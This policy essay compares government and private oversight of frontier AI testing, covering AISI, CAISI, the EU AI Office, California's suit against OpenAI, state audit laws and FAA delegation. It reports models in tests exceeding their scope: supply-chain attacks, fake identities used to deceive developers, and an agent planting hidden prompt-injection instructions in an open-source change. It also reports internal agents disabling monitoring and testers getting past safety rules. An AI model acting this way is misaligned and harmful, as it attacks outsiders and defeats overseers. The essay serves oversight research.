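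Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) names the models in some of its results and pools results in a Frontier AI Trends Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the trends report isn't meant to recommend policy. One of the trends report's findings was that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round a newer model's safety rules, compared with minutes for a previous generation. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

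In 2025, the government refocused CAISI on national security. Hurel and colleagues report that its tasks now include looking for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. One of its most detailed published evaluations, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need permission to test them.

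### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

In September 2026, AISI published a test of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaves when it can exceed its instructions. The institute gave the model a security exercise with a defined set of targets, in a simulation that included a fake internet. It had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people build on. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

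AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often sent a request for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after its reasoning had identified the reply as probably automated.

In its safety overview, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra overstepped its scope more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right. OpenAI reported on a new suite of alignment tests, whereas AISI drew on incidents that had already happened, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one dangerous kind of situation. But someone who had read only OpenAI's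 overview would have expected Astra to overstep less often in AISI's simulation.

AISI couldn't have learned this through the public product, because the filters would have blocked many of the attacks and hidden the model's readiness to try them. The result is also less applicable to customers, who use the model with the filters on. AISI regards simulation awareness as the test's main weakness, since GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that nothing was real. A private evaluator with the same model and permissions could presumably have run the same test, so this is good evidence for the value of access but weak evidence for the value of a public tester.

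AISI had access to the model before its release but posted the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling it out. An agency with no power over the release can warn the developer early, but in this case the first customers received the model before the warning was published.

### Tests that reached real people

Two months earlier, AISI had run a similar test on the real internet. Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026), citing the institute's own disclosure, reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and open-source software projects in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

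The agents' task was to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking practice, and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says that AISI connected them to the internet so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also turned off the cyber classifiers. The instructions identified the networks in scope and ruled out several other systems, but nobody told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

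One agent tried to get a change accepted into a real open-source project. The change contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI system that read it, and a second agent posed as a reviewer who had checked the code. The attack failed because a person spotted the bad code and rejected it, according to an expert quoted by SecurityBrief UK.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. With the filters off too, he thought attacks on real targets were unsurprising. AISI's decision is harder to defend because it started these runs four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

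The September simulation leaves open whether a model would mislead real developers. The July experiment answered that objection to simulated tests, because two models tried to exploit real people or projects. But the people targeted hadn't agreed to take part, and their vigilance was the last safeguard.

AISI's reporting was better than its precautions. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the last run, and on 1 October its blog described security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do. But AISI was reporting on its own tests, and outside oversight is supposed to replace that kind of self-reporting when a developer has an accident. A public tester that runs dangerous models needs somebody else to check its containment too.

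### One model, two testers

A private company, Irregular, also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, which allows a rare comparison between government and private testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses across a range of targets. Its average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection, it averaged 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular concluded that these abilities didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

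A result AISI published in December seems to contradict this. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has protections that include monitored machines and a separate workstation for administrators, and it has no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

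The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". AISI's network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Fully hardened targets could be much harder to break into. On the other hand, AISI let a run go on for days, and a model can look incapable if a tester stops it too soon.

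The comparison can't be used to estimate how much the results depend on who ran the test, because the targets differed and the testers' time limits and tools may have differed too. To show whether an agency or a company judges hacking ability better, both would have to attack the same network with the same version of the model and the same budget. AISI could arrange this by giving Irregular a copy of Zero Energy.

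AISI had misjudged its own test too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on each of its first 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The response to AISI's findings shows an advantage of being inside government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had helped review the design of the range. When the results came out, it told organisations to reassess their defences and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. AISI had also shared the findings with the prime minister before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Irregular can publish a warning, but it can't issue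 national security advice. Still, AISI's position gave it no control over the product. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, with stronger safeguards than the version AISI tested.

### Powers of the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and does so through the AI Office.

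Under Article 91, the Commission can start by requiring a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make a request when the panel needs information for its work.

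Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after the panel has raised an alert. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

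Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses requests for information or access, misleads the Commission, ignores a requested measure or breaks its duties. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

If the AI Office had made AISI's discovery about GPT-6 Astra, it could have demanded OpenAI's test results and, if its concerns were serious enough, required changes as a condition of keeping the model on sale in Europe, whereas AISI could tell OpenAI and publish a blog post. But by early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a requested measure or a fine under these articles. It may have sent requests for information, which it has no duty to publicise. The Act also lets the Office hold a "structured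 dialogue" with a developer before using its stronger powers, so the first months of enforcement could pass without any publicly visible action.

Even when the Office uses its powers, it may see less than METR can at Anthropic. The four articles don't mention interviews with staff or a desk in the company's offices. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. An internal model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it isn't clear how far the Office could investigate such a model if the developer never released it.

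### How California got its facts

California has no AI testing institute comparable to AISI, but its attorney general can demand documents and sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI. The state sued on 16 November.

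The central claim of California's lawsuit is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape. California argues that this broke its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance, which state law defines as a harm affecting a community or many people. No court has ruled on these claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies sought, including court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

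According to California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count is OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Most of the rest seems to have come from material that was already public. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited the company's later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack had appeared in the August report by Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI had invited in.

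The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI produced little in response to the subpoenas: public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office also says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also objected that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has identified.

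By the state's account, it got less from OpenAI than Wijk and colleagues did, even though it could compel information and they could not. OpenAI had given Wijk and colleagues transcripts and interviews. The state got a count of incidents and, it says, a thin file of redacted messages. OpenAI had good reason to treat the two differently, since anything it gives to a prosecutor can become evidence against it. Companies may therefore risk more by being open with an overseer that has more power to punish them.

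A lawsuit followed the subpoena, which allows the state to seek internal documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision. If the case gets that far, the state could learn things that OpenAI wouldn't show an invited auditor, though perhaps years after the breach. Developers can now see that findings they let outsiders publish may reappear in a lawsuit, which could make them more careful about whom they let in.

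Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers and that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information.

| Public body | Power over developers | Access on record | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Models before release, with cyber filters off | Results for some named models, trends across models, and its own July incident |
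| CAISI | None | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, among others | Evaluations of some models, including Chinese ones |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access, backed by the Commission's fines | None announced under Article 92 | No evaluation announced under Article 92 |
| California's attorney general | Can subpoena and sue | A count of incidents and, by its account, public and redacted material | The complaint |

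### The argument for public testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governments to run some of the tests themselves. It compares oversight in nine settings, mostly in the United States. Three concern cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the electricity grid and at government contractors. The other six are the certification of aircraft and radio devices, the auditing of company accounts and large online platforms, the monitoring of risk in financial products, and the approval of medical software.

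An audit involves three stages, which are designing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies check the auditors.

They then looked for conditions that might explain these differences. Four make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They also considered the industry's size and how much a few companies dominate it. They scored these conditions with rough proxies, using the danger's impact and likelihood in a national risk register for harm to outsiders, and the length of technical standards and the share still in development for uncertainty. Public bodies tended to do more where criticality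 was high and a few companies dominated.

They advise a government to first ask how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor chosen by one should be involved. If it isn't, the government should ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it cheaply. It can then match auditors to tasks. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

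The study's acknowledged weak point is that it describes who audits what without measuring how well any of the nine arrangements works. It also isn't presented as evidence that criticality causes public involvement. It rests on the assumption that oversight works well mainly when the auditor suits the conditions, so it can't show that a whole industry has chosen the wrong kind of auditor. Aviation is an awkward model for the same reason, since its regulator's heavy involvement didn't prevent the failures in the approval of the 737 MAX.

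Their criteria apply to frontier AI. A few companies build the systems, the risks are poorly understood, and a failure can hurt outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. But the argument from sensitive information assumes that a public body can run dangerous tests safely. AISI's July runs cast some doubt on that assumption. They put outsiders at risk, although no one has reported that they leaked a developer's secrets.

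Developers have also not followed the proposed division of work. In 2026, Anthropic gave its deepest known access to METR, a private nonprofit, while AISI's two best-known results came from running models with the filters off. Governments may have deeper access that they don't publicise, but on the public evidence METR sees more of Anthropic's inner workings than AISI does. AISI's tests are closer to those that Stein and colleagues would leave to the market.

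### The argument for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors, because they doubt government's expertise and speed and worry about concentrated power. Like Stein and colleagues, they accept that both public and private bodies have a role. Robert Trager co-wrote both papers, though the later paper's authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The two papers disagree mainly about who should see the most sensitive material.

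The work of AISI and CAISI suggests that government testers can understand the systems they test, despite doubts about their expertise. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra would overstep its instructions in a way that readers of OpenAI's overview wouldn't have expected. CAISI turned two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack. But AISI built its Zero Energy test with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the test still contained a configuration error. AISI and CAISI are also among the best-equipped government testers in the world, so their successes are weak evidence of what a smaller country could do.

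Money may be a bigger constraint than talent. The $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor was a fraction of AISI's budget, even though the United States is home to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR alone raised commitments of about seven times that amount in six months. An agency may fail to keep up because a legislature chose to underfund it, which doesn't show that public bodies are bound to be slow.

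The record on speed favours neither government nor private testers. AISI tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before their release but published after it. METR took about two months to publish the details of its March exercise at Anthropic. Models are outgrowing both government and private tests. Zero Energy took five months of work and was beaten on its first day of serious testing, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two of Irregular's categories. Government delay is clearer among the bodies with legal power. The EU adopted its law in 2024 but couldn't enforce these rules until August 2026, and California was still complaining about unanswered questions seven weeks after announcing its subpoena.

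The worry about concentrated power is harder to test, because no government yet controls frontier AI through its testing agency. AISI and CAISI can't stop a release. The worry applies more to the EU, where one institution can examine a model, require its withdrawal and impose a fine, although the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. CAISI shows a subtler problem. When the government redirected it towards national security and foreign AI, a single decision changed the priorities of the main federal tester of American models. A change of president wouldn't reset the priorities of several private auditors all at once, but developers can choose among those auditors, which is a different weakness.

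A related fear is that governments will go easy on an industry they depend on. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to budget projections, the funding helped turn a deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI. One lawsuit doesn't show that governments are immune to this pressure, and an elected attorney general has different incentives from a testing institute that needs developers to keep sending it models. But AISI has so far kept its access to OpenAI's models. After it published an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release.

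Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to keep private auditors honest. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They would grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet technically feasible for either government or private auditors.

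### Public power behind private evaluators

Some proposals would give private evaluators access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. The AI Act already provides a version of this under Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts who use its right of access, backed by the threat of fines. An expert from a nonprofit could examine a model that the developer would never have chosen to share with it. The government would lend its authority for a particular evaluation rather than license a firm to certify products.

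Stein and colleagues suggest a standing pool of auditors from which an authority would appoint firms according to their expertise. They also suggest funding public testers and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. If the authority chose the firm and handled the payment, the auditor wouldn't have to please the developer to get its next job. It might still have to please the authority, which could matter if the government has promoted a model or uses it.

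Developers' most respectable reason for refusing access is security, which Hurel and colleagues try to address. Google supported their project, and they consulted 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and civil society. They describe seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure of secrets and accounts left open after the work ends. They rate how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending queries to handling the model's internals, and assign safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. For instance, an evaluator might get access for a fixed period and only to what its task requires.

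If governments adopted a standard like this, developers would find it harder to turn away qualified evaluators by citing unspecified security risks. However, the framework covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. None of its seven dangers quite describes what went wrong at AISI in July, when the testers had legitimate access, nobody stole anything and the agents attacked third parties. A rule that guarantees evaluators access to models without safeguards would also need to specify where they may run the models, who monitors the runs and who compensates anyone harmed if a test escapes.

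## Private bodies acting for government: state AI laws and aircraft certification

The EU can appoint an outside expert for a single evaluation. Delegation is a standing version of this arrangement, and it is appealing because it gives private inspectors some of the state's authority without the state having to employ them. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that apply parts of this idea to AI. Their audit rules don't start until 2028 or 2029, so aircraft certification, which has used delegation for decades, offers better evidence of how it works.

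### How a regulatory market would work

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a plan to delegate the oversight of AI. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which the plan would regulate. They argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn goals into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge, but they end up making political choices that voters never authorized them to make. For example, a 2021 standards report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of a harm that judges, juries and specialist regulators usually handle under discrimination law.

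Under the plan, the government first decides what outcome it wants, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private bodies then apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of these regulators and requires every company in the industry to choose one and pay for its services. Companies can switch regulators.

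The licensed body can write rules, monitor the company and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. It might also invent new ways to regulate. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars could demand a data feed from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. The government audits the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the body's licence. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, distinguishes this from self-regulation on the grounds that the government, not the regulated company, determines the outcomes.

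Hadfield and Clark use the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license testers whose work justifies high confidence that a model doesn't give terrorists significant help. The group would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as testing methods improve.

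Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and the main argument of the plan's supporters is that a compulsory market for regulation would attract money and engineers to the job of controlling it. They doubt that hiring the same engineers into government would work as well, because public bodies aren't set up to take the financial risks of developing new technology. Under the plan, engineers who had built AI systems could leave and use what they know to start a regulator.

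A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Some audit the training data, some test the results and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts and sets its own targets. A company could then satisfy several countries through one regulator, without those countries agreeing on a common rule.

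Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The saving is much smaller for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies need supervision. They acknowledge that two or three developers may be too few to sustain a competitive market for regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI is therefore one of the harder industries in which to try their plan.

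### Whether licensed bodies would compete by being lenient

A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has a reason to pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk. In their design, regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because all of them must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep their licences. They add that rivals would have an incentive to expose a regulator that cheats, and that several regulators would give the government more sources of information about the industry.

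This reply depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient regulator. Suppose leniency brings in extra clients worth g in profit each year, the licence is worth V, and p is the chance each year that the government notices and revokes it. A regulator that cared only about money would be lenient whenever

g > pV

If g were $3 million and V were $30 million (both invented figures), the government would need a better than 10% chance of catching it each year. That might be achievable with self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count. But years could pass without a biological attack under either a strict or a lenient regulator, so the government would learn almost nothing about either from the absence of attacks. It would have to repeat some of the private tests or examine their methods closely. Hadfield and Clark's expert group could do this, but only if it had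 much of the expertise that governments supposedly can't recruit.

Having few regulators makes the problem worse. If there are only two and the government revokes one's licence, the other has a monopoly. Both regulators know this, which makes the threat of revocation less convincing.

Hadfield and Clark admit that their plan can't supply the political will to regulate. They cite the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of the 737 MAX as a warning, along with the credit rating agencies, which the law had shielded from liability for their errors and whose failure contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

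Alternatively, the government could assign the regulator and control its pay. The company could no longer reward leniency with its business, so g would fall towards zero. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change. But a regulator with guaranteed work has less reason to develop cheaper or better methods, and Hadfield and Clark wanted a market to provide that incentive.

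### The duty to hire an auditor in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires the companies it calls large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no such requirement. The Illinois House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

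The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the fee can't depend on the audit's result and that the developer and auditor can have no other financial interest in each other. The auditor must also have technical expertise. These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

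The auditor is entitled to whatever access is reasonably necessary for the audit, which is more than METR or the AI Security Institute can demand from a developer today. What counts as "reasonably necessary" is open to dispute and depends on the audit's purpose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as judging whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Skadden says the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls for compliance.

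An audit of compliance may miss faults that a safety test would find. The act requires developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risks of using their own models internally. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor its AI agents, an auditor might check only that the monitors exist and that staff review the alarms. That check could easily have missed the weaknesses David Rein found by attacking such a system at Anthropic. Whether Illinois auditors look for such weaknesses will depend on how they and the state interpret the law.

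According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the act requires publication of an audit summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those sums are small for a frontier developer, so fear of embarrassment may motivate compliance more than the fines do.

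### California's designated and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and work out how to suspend or terminate a designation. Grounds will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. A designated organisation can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but it must reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

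The law gives these organisations no right of access to any developer. They must report each year to the agency and the state legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at particular companies. SB 813 also departs from Hadfield and Clark's plan, in which the government defines the outcome, by asking each applicant to propose its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in how the state chooses its auditors.

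The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit is one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors mostly have to supply information to register, including contact details, qualifications, a short description of their services and an account of their procedures. The agency must state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement.

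AB 1405's rules on conduct are more demanding. An auditor can't evaluate its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant post at the audited company in the past 12 months. Its staff can't discuss employment with the company during an audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterward, but the enacted law lets them look for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Staff who hope to work for the company may therefore be reluctant to upset it during the audit.

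The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must identify any important gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to the auditor. This doesn't guarantee access, but it makes a refusal harder to hide from the report's readers. Anyone can report auditor misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

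| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the auditor | The act sets tests of competence and independence | A state agency designates it | A state agency registers it, without endorsement |
| Who selects it | The developer, which must hire one | Any company that wants one | Any company that wants or needs one |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The assessed company may pay, on the same condition | The law allows reasonable pay and doesn't name the payer |
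| Guaranteed access | What is reasonably necessary | None | None, but the report must disclose gaps |
| Who sees the findings | The public, after redaction, and state officials | No rule on publishing findings | The audited company |
| Legal effect | Penalties for breaking the act | Some audits count as evidence in a lawsuit | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Start | 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 2029 |

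None of these laws fully delegates oversight to a private body. The Illinois act requires developers to hire an auditor, but the auditor doesn't act for the state. California will designate expert auditors under SB 813, but developers don't have to use them. A developer covered by the Illinois act could voluntarily hire an auditor designated by California, which would combine a mandatory audit with some public control over who conducts it.

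### The certificate that California dropped

California came closer to delegation in its early drafts of SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements.

Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, a ground for escaping liability even if the rest of the claim were true. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

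The enacted law contains neither. A court can consider that an audit followed a recognised standard, but that doesn't settle the case. The legislature also narrowed what an audit covers. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final definition covers only the controls needed to comply with state law.

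Legal protection gives developers a reason to accept an inspection that the state hasn't made compulsory. Under California's early drafts, it would also have given the certifier power over developers, because losing a certificate would have exposed them to lawsuits. But it would have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them, which raises g, the profit from going easy on clients. A state that offers such protection needs to supervise its certifiers much more closely, and the drafts would have given that job to an attorney general's office with no record of testing AI models. The final law avoids this danger but gives developers little reason to take part.

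### Scale AI as an authorised tester

The federal government tried a lighter form of delegation in February 2025. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose the company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

The institute and Scale were to develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer. They could test a model once and, if they chose, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale argued that without private testers, governments would have to build their own expensive facilities and still couldn't meet demand. It expected the tests to cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and compared the tests to college readiness tests.

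The arrangement delegated testing to Scale without giving it any of the state's power. It might have produced useful standard tests, but Scale couldn't compel developers to take part, so a company with a dangerous model could have stayed away. A developer that did take part could keep results it disliked from the institute.

Scale's independence was also open to question because it mainly supplies training data for AI, so developers that might want testing could also be its customers. In June 2025, four months after the announcement, Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. This doesn't show that any test was biased, but it does show that a developer can buy nearly half of an independent tester soon after an agency authorises it. A licence therefore needs ownership conditions that still apply after it is granted.

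### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has used private delegates for decades. It previously appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who reported to FAA staff. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it authorise a whole company to set up a unit of employees who approve work on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit began operating in 2009. By 2019 it had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff.

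To get a new design approved, a manufacturer proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which evidence to judge itself and which to leave to the delegates. Company engineers then carry out the tests and analyses, and a delegate or an FAA engineer decides whether the results satisfy the rule. The FAA issues the final certificate for the design, but Boeing employees may have approved most of the evidence behind it.

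The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots couldn't recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What the inquiries found

Several official bodies investigated the certification, and they found failures of access, independence and expertise.

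The government was the side that lacked access to information. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended its use to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

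Boeing's delegates had full employee access because they worked for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the delegates knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

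The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show why those four delegates stayed silent, but it suggests that delegates who spoke up had reason to fear for their careers. The FAA had trouble with independence too, and the committee described cases in which the agency's managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

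In 2019, a panel of NASA and aviation authorities from several countries examined the FAA's competence. It concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's approach was adequate. It also questioned whether the oversight office had enough experienced staff. The panel believed the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer review if they had fully understood MCAS.

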